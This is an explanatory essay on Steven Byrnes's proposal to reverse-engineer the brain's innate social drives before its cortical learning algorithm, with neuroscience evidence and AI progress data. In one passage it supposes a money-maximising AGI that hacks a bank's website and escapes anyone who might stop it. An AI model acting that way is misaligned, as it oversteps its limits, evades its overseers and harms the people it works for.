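# Studying the brain's innate drives and social instincts before its cortical learning algorithm

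## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Some AI safety researchers propose that brain researchers work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem, two regions at the base of the brain, produce innate drives and social instincts before they work out the general learning algorithm of the cortex. They argue that understanding the drives would help people make brain-inspired AI safe, while understanding the cortical algorithm would mainly help make it powerful.

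The proposal's main advocate is Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. In his account, an innate drive is a genetically specified circuit that makes some situations rewarding or aversive before any learning. For example, food is rewarding to a hungry animal, and pain is aversive. A social instinct is an innate drive or reaction that concerns other individuals. Examples are the instincts behind parental care, sympathy, rivalry and the wish for approval. Drive research is the study of how innate circuits compute these rewards, urges and reactions. Cortical learning research is the study of the general algorithm by which the cortex and its partner structures learn from experience. Both draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

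### Learning from reward

Suppose a rat starts at a junction in a small maze, where one arm leads to a dead end and the other to a piece of cheese. The rat's situation at a given moment is the state, written s, so the junction is one state and the arm with the cheese is another. Turning left or right is an action. The reward, r, is a number for how good or bad the immediate outcome is, such as 10 for the cheese, 0 for bare floor, and a negative number for an electric shock. The value of a state, V(s), is the rat's current estimate of all the reward still to come from there, with later reward counting for less.

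Each time the rat moves from a state s to a new state s′, it can compare what it expected with what it now has reason to expect. The difference is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks future reward. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of state s, and V(s) is the old estimate. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the rat raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the rat lowers V(s).

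Suppose γ is 0.9, the rat corrects its estimates by half of each error, and every value starts at zero. On its first run the rat wanders into the right arm and eats the cheese, which ends the run. No further reward follows, so δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the arm goes from 0 to 5. On the second run the rat steps from the junction into the same arm. It hasn't eaten yet, but the arm now has a value, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of the junction goes from 0 to 2.25. When the rat reaches the cheese again, the error is only 10 − 5 = 5. After many runs the arm's value settles near 10 and the junction's near 9, so a reward at the end of the path influences a choice at the beginning. By then the cheese produces almost no error, because the rat expects it.

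Computer scientists call this method temporal-difference learning. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, report that some brain systems, including the striatum, appear to use some form of it. The method needs only information from neighbouring moments, so it is fairly easy to reconcile with what neuroscientists know about nerve cells. But it works poorly for long chains of small steps. They point out that a person can travel from London to Chicago without rediscovering the route one footstep at a time. Byrnes therefore thinks that the brain runs a model-based version, in which the learner also builds a model of the world and can try out a plan in imagination before acting on it.

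### Two questions about reward

The prediction-error formula takes the reward r as an input and describes only what the learner does with it, so it doesn't explain why cheese counts for 10. In a living rat, some circuit has to produce that number from taste, smell and the state of the body, and a lower one when the rat has just eaten. A learner's reward function is the rule that determines how much reward it receives in a given situation.

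The learning question is how the learner changes when reward arrives, and the reward question is how the brain calculates the reward r. Research on cortical learning mainly addresses the first, and research on drives addresses the second. Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, makes the same distinction and calls the two questions more or less independent. An experimenter who wants to know how rats learn needs one reliable reward and one reliable punishment, such as cheese and electric shocks, but doesn't need to know how the rat's brain evaluates either.

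The cheese example shows that people can study learning without knowing the reward function, but not that they can work out the reward function without knowing how the learner works. The second task is harder for social instincts, because much of what pleases or shames a person, such as a colleague's good opinion, involves concepts that the person had to learn.

Byrnes also has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on the learning question and practically none that directly address the reward question. His claim depends on the word "directly", because laboratories have traced hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and for mating in mice. An essay by Marblestone in the magazine *Asterisk* cites two such projects. That work surely bears on how a brain calculates reward, even if the experimenters are not trying to write down a reward function.

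Reward and value are easy to confuse because everyday speech uses "rewarding" for both. A person's liking for money, for example, must be learned, because no gene could specify a reaction to banknotes. It is an entry in V that traces back through other things that were already rewarding, and ultimately to the reward function. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this dependence on reward with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games. If its reward were set to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever. The formula gives the same result for the rat. If r is zero everywhere and all values start at zero, every δ is zero and the rat never comes to prefer one arm to the other.

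### The brain regions involved

Six structures come up repeatedly in the debate. The last column of the table shows where each falls in Byrnes's two-part division of the brain.

| Structure | Where it lies | What neuroscientists commonly credit it with | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet of the brain | Perception, language, planning, voluntary movement | Learning |
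| Striatum | Deep inside each hemisphere, beneath the cortex | Selecting actions and forming habits in the light of past reward | Learning |
| Amygdala | An almond-shaped cluster inside each temporal lobe | Learning which things signal danger or reward | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | The base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland | Hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones; also sex, aggression and parental care | Steering |
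| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord | Breathing, heartbeat, sleep and waking, many reflexes | Steering |
| Dopamine neurons | Mostly in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem, with fibres running up to the striatum and cortex | Carrying a signal that resembles δ | Steering, at the point of contact with the learner |

Byrnes uses the term "learning subsystem" for the parts of the brain that he believes learn from scratch. Their output is of little use to the animal early in life, and becomes useful as experience adjusts a very large number of connections. He includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. He estimates that these parts make up more than 90% of the brain's volume.

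The steering subsystem is his name for the parts of the brain that the genome mostly specifies, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs reflexes that an animal needs from birth and sends the learning subsystem reward and other training signals. Marblestone notes that these structures also change somewhat with experience, though far less than the cortex does. He uses the division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn social deception, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. On this account, the two species differ chiefly in what their steering subsystems reward.

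Dopamine neurons bear on both questions. To produce δ, a brain has to combine r, which on Byrnes's picture comes from the steering subsystem, with estimates of V, which come from the learning subsystem. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists who are good at algorithms study the brainstem only in the few places where it connects to the learning subsystem in this way, because they want to know what a reward signal does once it exists. Only some dopamine responses match δ. Fruit flies have about twenty types of dopamine neuron, which Marblestone and colleagues describe as training separate odour classifiers in separate compartments of the fly's brain. An animal may therefore have many teaching signals, rather than just one like the rat in the maze.

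### Brain-like AGI, alignment and differential technology development

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could do roughly everything human intelligence can do. Brain-like AGI would use learning principles similar to the brain's, whether its designers copied them from neuroscience or reinvented them. Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, expects such a system to have much in common with a known type of reinforcement learning, in which one component (the actor) makes choices, another (the critic) estimates value, and both use a model of the world. He adds that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain in full. This is part of why he thinks someone could build it before anyone understands human drives.

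The proposal depends on someone eventually building brain-like AI. Today's large language models are not brain-like in this sense, because they get most of their abilities from predicting human text and their stored knowledge stays fixed after training. Byrnes doubts that they will develop into AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and Marblestone concedes that if those researchers are right, this model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

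Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its designers intend, or what is good for people. For brain-like AGI, Byrnes describes the problem as a slot in the source code where the programmers must put a reward function. They could put any function there, but he argues that the wrong one would make the system callously indifferent to human welfare, and nobody yet knows what the right one is. Human social instincts interest him because people generally care about one another, and he thinks this caring comes directly or indirectly from a reward function that evolution has already produced.

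The argument about order is an application of differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this policy in a 2002 paper on existential risks, under the name "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology that is both feasible and lucrative, but that people could have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. For example, someone who fears engineered viruses might fund vaccines but not virus engineering.

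Byrnes applies this to neuroscience in his concluding post, where he rates research programmes out of five stars. Reverse-engineering human social instincts gets five. Unravelling the details of the brain's learning algorithms gets minus five, because he wants humanity to know whether and how it can use a brain-like AGI safely long before it can build one. Checking whether his own account of the brain is correct gets three. He deducts one of the two missing stars because such checking would stray too close to the learning algorithms. This is awkward for the proposal, because it rests on a theory of the brain that its main advocate is a little wary of seeing people test in full.

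### How the proposal took shape

The oldest idea in the proposal is that evolution builds goals for learning into the brain. Marblestone and colleagues described this in terms of machine learning, where a cost function measures the error that training tries to reduce. They hypothesised that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as the animal grows up, and that the genome helps to specify them. One of their reasons was that it may be much easier for evolution to specify a cost function that lets an animal learn a solution quickly than to specify the solution itself.

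Marblestone and colleagues took their best example from a computational model that Shimon Ullman and colleagues published in 2012. An infant has to learn to recognise hands without anyone labelling them. Because hands move things, a simple detector for moments when one object sets another in motion can pick out likely hands. A learner can use those cases to find out what hands look like and where on a body they belong. If the learner also has a crude face detector and assumes that faces tend to look towards hands, it can begin to work out where people are looking. The trained system outperforms the crude rule it started with because it combines several kinds of cue. Marblestone and colleagues call such starter signals "bootstrap cost functions".

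Their paper differs from the later proposal in two ways. They did not group the innate signals into one steering subsystem, and suggested that a hand detector might be in the retina or early visual areas. They also wanted neuroscience and machine learning to help each other in all areas, including the cortex's learning algorithm.

In 2017, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly wrote about the safety of "neuromorphic" AGI, which imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that it is appropriate to reason about the behaviour and safety of this kind of AI, unlike others, by analogy with people. They suggested that drives towards social interaction might help make such a system friendly to humans, and might also be essential for its cognitive abilities to develop at all. If so, research on social drives would contribute to AI capabilities as well as safety. Byrnes thinks these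 drives are not essential for general intelligence, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, whose general intelligence is intact although their social instincts seem very different from other people's.

Byrnes published his fifteen-part series in 2022, bringing together the two-part brain, the reward question and the argument about order. He admits that its neuroscience is bold, that as far as he knows nobody has yet written a careful analysis of it, and that if it is wrong the rest of the series should be discarded too. He revised all fifteen posts in January 2026. By then he had written several essays on how particular social drives might work. The revised conclusion lists a companion programme, "reward function design", in which AI researchers would study what reward functions should be. He thinks they have spent nearly all their effort on how to maximise them.

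Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay brought Byrnes's framework to a wider readership. He names three ingredients of modern AI: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He writes that researchers have substantially mastered the first two, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". A reader can accept this argument from neglect without believing that research on the cortex is dangerous. Marblestone is also more cautious than Byrnes about the benefits. He expects that testing the framework would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

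## Why the order of discovery might matter

Byrnes's argument about order turns on what would happen if someone worked out the cortical learning algorithm while human drives were still a mystery. He put it forward in 2023, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The learning algorithm of the cortex and its partner structures is enough, or very nearly enough, for AGI.
2. Builders who do not know how human drives work cannot install them, so they would have to give the AGI other motives.
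3. They would probably build it anyway.
4. Researchers should therefore understand the drives first, ideally by a wide margin.

The conclusion also depends on two unlisted claims, that the other motives are worse than human ones and that knowledge of human drives helps people make AI safe.

### The premises

Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, defends the premises most fully. He thinks an AGI would need a few drives to become intelligent, and curiosity is his main example. A newly started AGI knows nothing, so something has to push it to explore. Once it has learned that gathering information is useful, its designers could probably switch the drive off. He suspects it would also need a drive to attend to people and language, because curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever.

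Even on his own account, the cortical algorithm needs some starter drives. He expects these to be fairly easy to supply, and software can already tell human speech from other sounds, for example. But he admits that they might be very hard. Some drive research would therefore help people build AGI, so the argument about order favours research on social drives, not on drives in general.

Byrnes argues that an AGI could do without compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness, citing sociopaths, people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. They all have general intelligence, although their social instincts differ greatly. These cases are good evidence that people can have general intelligence despite large changes in the social drives, but weaker evidence that it could develop without any such drives, because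 none of these people lacks social instincts altogether.

He argues for the learner's importance partly by comparing species. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain's volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. The trend suggests that flexible intelligence needs a large learner, but it can't show that one is sufficient.

The builders might choose other motives. Suppose, for example, that a company wants an AI that makes money. The obvious reward r is the increase in the company's bank balance. While the AI is weak, it earns money in roughly the ways its programmers had in mind. Once it is capable enough, it can also borrow money or hack into the bank's website, and it has a reason to escape anyone who might stop it. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows the right reward function, so even a more conscientious company might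 not do better.

Jeff Hawkins, who works on reverse-engineering the cortex, divides the brain much as Byrnes does but thinks his own research is safe. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the cortex learns a model of the world, and that this model has no goals or values by itself. Byrnes accepts that a cortex alone might be harmless, but he replies that nobody plans to use one by itself, and that an AGI's safety depends on which motives its builders add.

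The third premise is that researchers will start work on altruism only when AGIs are already running. Byrnes expects this because they win jobs, grants and prestige by building capable systems, and they don't need to understand compassion to build one. By then they might not have long. He expects that getting from a complete algorithm to a trained AGI would take only a couple of years, and the relevant circuits could be "a frightfully complicated mess". He wants a wide margin because people would need time to turn a description of neurons into a reward function, and more time to find out what it does.

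### What developers could do under each order

Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, describes two ways to align a brain-like AGI. In "controlled AGI", developers decide what they want the AGI to aim at and try to instil that aim directly. In "social-instinct AGI", they copy the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, perhaps with edits, and rely on those drives to produce decent aims. He recommends work on both, because developers could combine them and nobody knows whether either is feasible.

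Developers can attempt the social-instinct approach only if someone has worked out human drives in time, whereas attempting the controlled approach requires no knowledge of them.

| Order of discovery | What developers could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Drives first | Prepare reward functions based on human drives before brain-like AGI exists, and try them in simpler learners | Test them in a full brain-like learner, or make sure that competitors adopt them |
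| Cortex first | Build a capable AGI with a convenient reward, or attempt controlled AGI | Give it human-like compassion, even if they wanted to |
| Both together | Build an AGI with human-like drives from the start | Spend years checking the drives without the risk that someone else launches an AGI that lacks them |
| Neither | Develop other kinds of AI, and work on alignment by other means | Build brain-like AGI from neuroscience, or borrow from human drives |

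AI researchers could still build brain-like AGI in the "neither" row, because they might reinvent the cortical algorithm without help from neuroscience.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against trying to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, but it makes a similar distinction. It allows that some of the work involved may do more good than harm, particularly work that does not try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. This is modest support, since the essay cites Byrnes for the point and its author claims no expertise in neuroscience.

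### The separate argument for delay

Byrnes has a second reason to want the cortical learning algorithm to be discovered late. If AGI arrives later, people will have more time for every kind of alignment research, including research unrelated to the brain.

The argument about order is easy to confuse with the argument for delay, because both give reasons to slow down cortical research. Let C be the year someone works out the cortical algorithm, and D the year someone understands the social drives well enough to use them. The argument about order concerns the gap, C − D, while the argument for delay concerns only C.

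Suppose, for illustration, that C would be 2040 and D would be 2050 if nobody intervened, so the drives would come ten years too late. Funding drive research might bring D forward to 2035. D would then come five years before C, but alignment researchers in general would gain no time, because C would still be 2040. If cortical researchers instead slowed down enough to move C to 2055, D would also come five years before C, and everyone working on alignment would gain fifteen years. Someone who accepts only the argument about order can be content with funding drive research, but someone who accepts only the argument for delay has no particular reason to fund it.

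A delay would also make it more likely that someone reaches AGI by another route first, which Byrnes doesn't count strongly for or against delaying. International rivalry and computer security might get better or worse, chips will probably get cheaper, and each year brings some chance of an engineered pandemic. He judges that none of these effects outweighs the extra time for alignment research, but a critic could weigh them differently. For instance, if chips keep getting cheaper, an algorithm discovered in 2055 could run on far more machines from its first day than one discovered in 2040.

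### Which parts of the brain researchers study

Byrnes believes neuroscience is heading for the order he fears. In 2023 he estimated that almost 100% of the best researchers with a knack for AI and algorithms focus on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

Publication counts allow a partial test. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, collected about 346,000 papers from 1975 to 2024 and used a language model to extract up to ten key terms from each title and abstract (*Methods for 'State of Neuroscience 2025' interactive map*). The hippocampus leads the resulting ranking of brain regions with 18,915 papers, while the frontal cortex has 7,904 and the striatum 5,567 (*Trend analysis*). The hypothalamus is thirteenth with 2,600, about a seventh of the hippocampus's total. The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025) describes the hypothalamus as a popular topic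 in the 1970s and 1980s that has since declined.

The imbalance is real but milder than Byrnes describes. The visual cortex has only about 40% more papers than the hypothalamus, which is a much smaller structure. The Transmitter also left out journals that cover fields besides neuroscience, so it probably missed many papers on hormones and appetite.

The larger problem is that the counts do not show why anyone studied a region. A paper on the hypothalamus may be about blood pressure, and one on the substantia nigra, a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons, may be about Parkinson's disease. Byrnes's claim is about researchers who think in terms of algorithms, and no count of publications or grants seems to sort them by the region they study. Someone could probably make one using data from *The evolving landscape of neuroscience*, which groups abstracts from 1999 to 2023 into 175 clusters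 and uses a language model to describe the methods typical of each, including computational ones. Those data could show how much of the computational work concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem. For now, the claim rests on Byrnes's impression of the field.

Brain mapping is a more specific example of neglect. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne complain that laboratories have mapped cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex in fine detail, but that these pieces leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

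Byrnes also thinks the cortex is easier to understand. Its structure is fairly uniform, so a researcher who understands how one patch learns may understand most of the rest. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, which researchers may have to work out one at a time. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits Byrnes's description, although having many parts doesn't by itself make a system hard to understand. Researchers have also studied the cortex intensively for decades without finding its algorithm. And the comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of studying the hypothalamus, because the proposal doesn't require explaining all of its functions, such as how it controls body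 temperature.

If Byrnes is right on both counts, researchers will by default understand the cortex's learning algorithm before they understand the brain's innate drives. A small increase in funding for research on drives would probably not reverse that order.

### If AGI comes from language models

The argument so far assumes that AGI will use something like the cortex's algorithm. If companies instead build AGI by improving large language models, nobody will need to reverse-engineer the cortex, and it will hardly matter which part of the brain neuroscientists explain first.

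In 2023 Byrnes expected language models and their successors to keep improving for a while and come into wide use, but to plateau before they could radically transform the world. Measurements since then show no plateau. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). A correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) lowered recent values by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. By May 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything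 longer.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives the model of that name a score of 167. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

Byrnes has changed his wording more than his view. In December 2025 he still guessed that training methods like those used for language models would plateau short of AGI as he defines it, though he conceded that they had not yet done so. Early in 2026 he said that "plateau" had never been the right word. He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better at chess, and that language models may likewise keep improving in many ways while remaining weaker than people in others. He also admitted that the models' present abilities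 would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to make a forecast.

Byrnes now describes a narrower limit. He thinks that language models, which mostly imitate what people have written, can't keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years. That would require a model to store its discoveries in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not just in the text in front of it. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. People in that position invented language, science and a global economy, and he doubts that the models would. He still held this view in July 2026, when he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

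His 2023 forecast had no date, so steady progress can't refute it, but every further year of progress makes it less plausible. The narrower claim is harder to check, because METR's tasks last hours and the thought experiment lasts millennia. Mathematics is a closer test, because a good problem can require ideas that are not in any textbook. Byrnes attributes the models' success at mathematical Olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of similar problems already published. That explanation is less convincing for the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of original research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Still, solving a problem that someone else has posed is different from developing a new field over many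 years.

His best reply holds even if he is wrong about language models. Nobody has yet built AGI as he defines it, so he thinks safety researchers should prepare for several possible kinds, and far fewer of them are preparing for brain-like AGI than for language models. He is glad that others work on language model safety. On this view, drive research is insurance in case AGI turns out to be brain-like, and it is worth less to anyone who thinks language models will probably be enough to reach AGI.

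A middle case is that someone finds a way for language models to keep learning in an open-ended way. Byrnes thinks the models would then become less friendly and more ruthless. Their designers would have to decide what to reward, and knowledge of human drives might help them, so there would still be a case for studying those drives. But the case for holding back research on the cortex would be much weaker, because the dangerous algorithm would have come from computer science.

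### If developers ignore the drives, or learn about them too late

Even if neuroscientists explain the social drives before brain-like AGI arrives, developers might still leave them out. Byrnes himself says that getting human drives into an AGI requires someone to figure out exactly how they work and someone to convince the developers to include them. Neuroscience can meet only the first requirement. In *Two paths forward*, he adds that in a world with many AGIs, competition would tend to replace generous ones with selfish and ruthless ones.

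He answers that developers will eventually want this knowledge for their own reasons. He expects them to start with obvious reward functions and, whenever the AI misbehaves, to switch it off, adjust the reward and try again. At some level of capability, that procedure becomes dangerous. Developers who notice in time will search the scientific literature for a better reward function, and he wants them to find one there. This is a reasonable hope for careful developers, but it doesn't address careless ones, and a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

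The knowledge could also come too late to use. When he revised his series in January 2026, Byrnes guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he allowed that it could come sooner or later. If it comes at the early end of that range and brain mapping takes as long as Marblestone expects, there would be little time to apply the results. Experiments on mice may not be enough either. Byrnes worries that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

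Partial knowledge might still be useful. Byrnes suggests that understanding the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour is a more realistic aim than a complete account. After publishing a sketch in 2024 of how human social instincts might work, he decided that further work on the brain would bring him diminishing returns, and he spent most of 2025 trying to apply what he had to alignment. He found that much harder than the neuroscience. If his experience is typical, discoveries about drives may need to come long before the learning algorithm is understood, to leave time to apply them to alignment.

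## Whether the brain divides into a learner and a fixed controller

The plan to study the brain's drives before its learning algorithm assumes that the two occupy different parts of the brain. If evolution had spread innate social knowledge through the cortex, researchers could not describe human drives without also describing the cortex. People who built an AGI by copying the cortex might then copy some of the drives too, which would make a capable AGI without compassion less likely.

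### What "learning from scratch" means

Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, says a brain region learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would. He compares the cortex to a memory system, which is valuable even though a newborn has nothing yet to recall.

The definition allows a lot of innate structure. The genome can specify the rules by which connections change, the rules for turning stored information into output, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. Byrnes would still use the term if 50,000 patches of cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms, though he doesn't think they do. The definition rules out innate content, so no patch of cortex can recognise a snake or produce a well-timed smile before it has learned to.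 Byrnes disagrees with some researchers who think evolution "pretrained" the cortex so that it starts life with useful skills.

Learning from scratch is also different from learning from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird's learning subsystem could work out how to sing it by trial and error, and the song would still be innate in the everyday sense.

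Byrnes has changed the boundary between his two subsystems once. He removed the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, from the learning subsystem because parts of it seem to be an extension of the brainstem.

Studying newborns is the obvious way to test whether the cortex starts out empty, but their apparent abilities are hard to interpret. Some may not be real. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Other abilities may be learned early, since a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds and may have begun learning in the womb. Even a real, unlearned ability may come from the brainstem. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eye, face, head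 or limb movements and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. That fits his theory, but a cortex that doesn't yet control movement isn't necessarily empty, because innate abilities could develop after birth without learning, as teeth do.

### Uniform and rewired cortex

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, performs the same basic operation. Byrnes accepts this idea, known as cortical uniformity, with allowances for differences in cell shape, thickness and wiring. He points out that six-layered cortex shades gradually into the simpler three-layered kind, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms.

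Uniformity supports the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Adults use separate patches of cortex for tasks as different as vision, language and planning. If the patches run much the same algorithm, the differences between them presumably come from what each patch receives and learns. Similarly, one artificial network architecture can learn to produce text, images or music.

In the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested how sensory input affects the cortex in newborn ferrets. They damaged the structures that normally receive fibres from the eyes and cut off the usual input to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex. In the adult ferrets, cells in the auditory cortex responded to light. Many responded most strongly to edges at a particular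 angle and formed a map of angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although the map was less orderly than a normal one.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what such ferrets perceive. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the lights only to the normal hemisphere. When they later showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the spout for lights, treating the signal as visual even though it arrived in auditory cortex.

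In 1991, Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary reported transplanting embryonic visual cortex into the region of newborn rats' brains that receives signals from the whiskers. The transplants developed barrels, clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex does not normally form barrels.

These experiments show that input greatly influences what a patch of cortex becomes, but not that the patch began with no content. The ferrets' untidy maps suggest that auditory and visual cortex differ somewhat from the start. A 2017 study by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues comes closer to the distinction Byrnes draws. They raised macaque monkeys without letting them see faces. The monkeys' visual cortex had the usual orderly maps of the visual field and patches that responded to other categories, such as hands, but it lacked the usual patches for faces. That is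 roughly what you would expect if the layout is innate and the content is learned.

Byrnes also argues from granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. He thinks the fine details of this mixing are random. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. If the mixing is random, circuits further along must learn what the result means before they can use it. The argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have granule cells.

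Byrnes is confident in the theory mainly because he has assumed it and then found satisfying explanations for many facts about the brain. This is a respectable reason to keep working on a theory, but other people can't easily check it, and a flexible theory can produce satisfying explanations even if it is wrong.

### Animals without a cortex

If the brainstem and hypothalamus contain most innate behaviour, much of it should survive the loss of the cortex. In 1981, Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sally Hamilton reported a test of this in hamsters whose neocortex they had destroyed at birth. The hamsters grew up normally and showed the usual behaviour of their species, including play and care of their young. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found in 1994 that young rats without a neocortex still invited one another to play, although their wrestling was somewhat different.

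Children born with little or no cortex are much more disabled than these rodents. But in 1999 Alan Shewmon, Gregory Holmes and Paul Byrne described four such children who could tell familiar people from strangers, had favourite pieces of music and reacted to events with appropriate emotions. So some social feeling does not require a normal cortex.

Such cases show what the rest of the brain can do, but not what an intact cortex contains at birth. Two of the findings are also hard to reconcile with a strict division. Murphy and colleagues destroyed additional tissue in some hamsters, including the cingulate cortex and part of the hippocampus, and those animals did not develop play and were worse mothers. Byrnes counts both structures as learners, so he would have to say that the hamsters needed something they had learned there, or that the operation disrupted circuits elsewhere. The children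 had learned to recognise people. The striatum or cerebellum might account for this, or parts of the brain outside the learning subsystem may learn more than Byrnes thinks.

### What the cell atlases show

Newer evidence comes from brain cell atlases, which catalogue the brain's cell types and their locations. Researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, and a computer groups cells with similar patterns into clusters, each of which is a candidate cell type. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses these atlases to argue for Byrnes's two subsystems.

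Their cell types come from *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), an atlas from their own laboratories and evidently the study that Marblestone cites. Langlieb and colleagues measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They clustered the nuclei by gene activity and kept splitting the clusters until no further split could be distinguished by at least three marker genes. This gave 4,998 clusters, of which 97% were neurons. They then located many of the clusters in thin slices of another mouse's brain. They measured each structure's diversity as the number of cell types needed to account for 95% of its mapped positions. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

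Chen and Macosko compare the number of types in each mouse brain region with the number of neurons there, which they take from the Blue Brain Cell Atlas. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but their subregions mostly repeat the same types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types for their size, and most of these types are rare. They describe the difference with a power law:

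T = aNᵇ

In the equation T = aN^b, T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, a is a constant, and b sets how quickly T grows with N. Chen and Macosko call the relationship sublinear in the learning subsystem, meaning that b is below 1, and superlinear in the steering subsystem, where b is above 1. If b were 0.2 in the learning subsystem and 1.2 in the steering subsystem, to use illustrative values, ten times as many neurons would come with about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

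They attribute this to the different jobs the parts do. A general learning algorithm can store more with more copies of the same unit, much as engineers can enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. This could be how the human cortex grew so much in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. To swallow safely, for example, an animal must move dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinate them with its breathing. Chen and Macosko borrow Byrnes's comparison of this machinery to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles specific rules, such as which tax form each state requires.

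A second atlas, by a largely separate team, supports the basic pattern. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 4 million mouse brain cells into 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal. The table shows how the neuronal clusters were distributed. The groups overlap a little, so their counts add up to more than the total.

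| Group of neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, including the hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and pallidum | 1,051 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and a small neighbouring structure | 148 |
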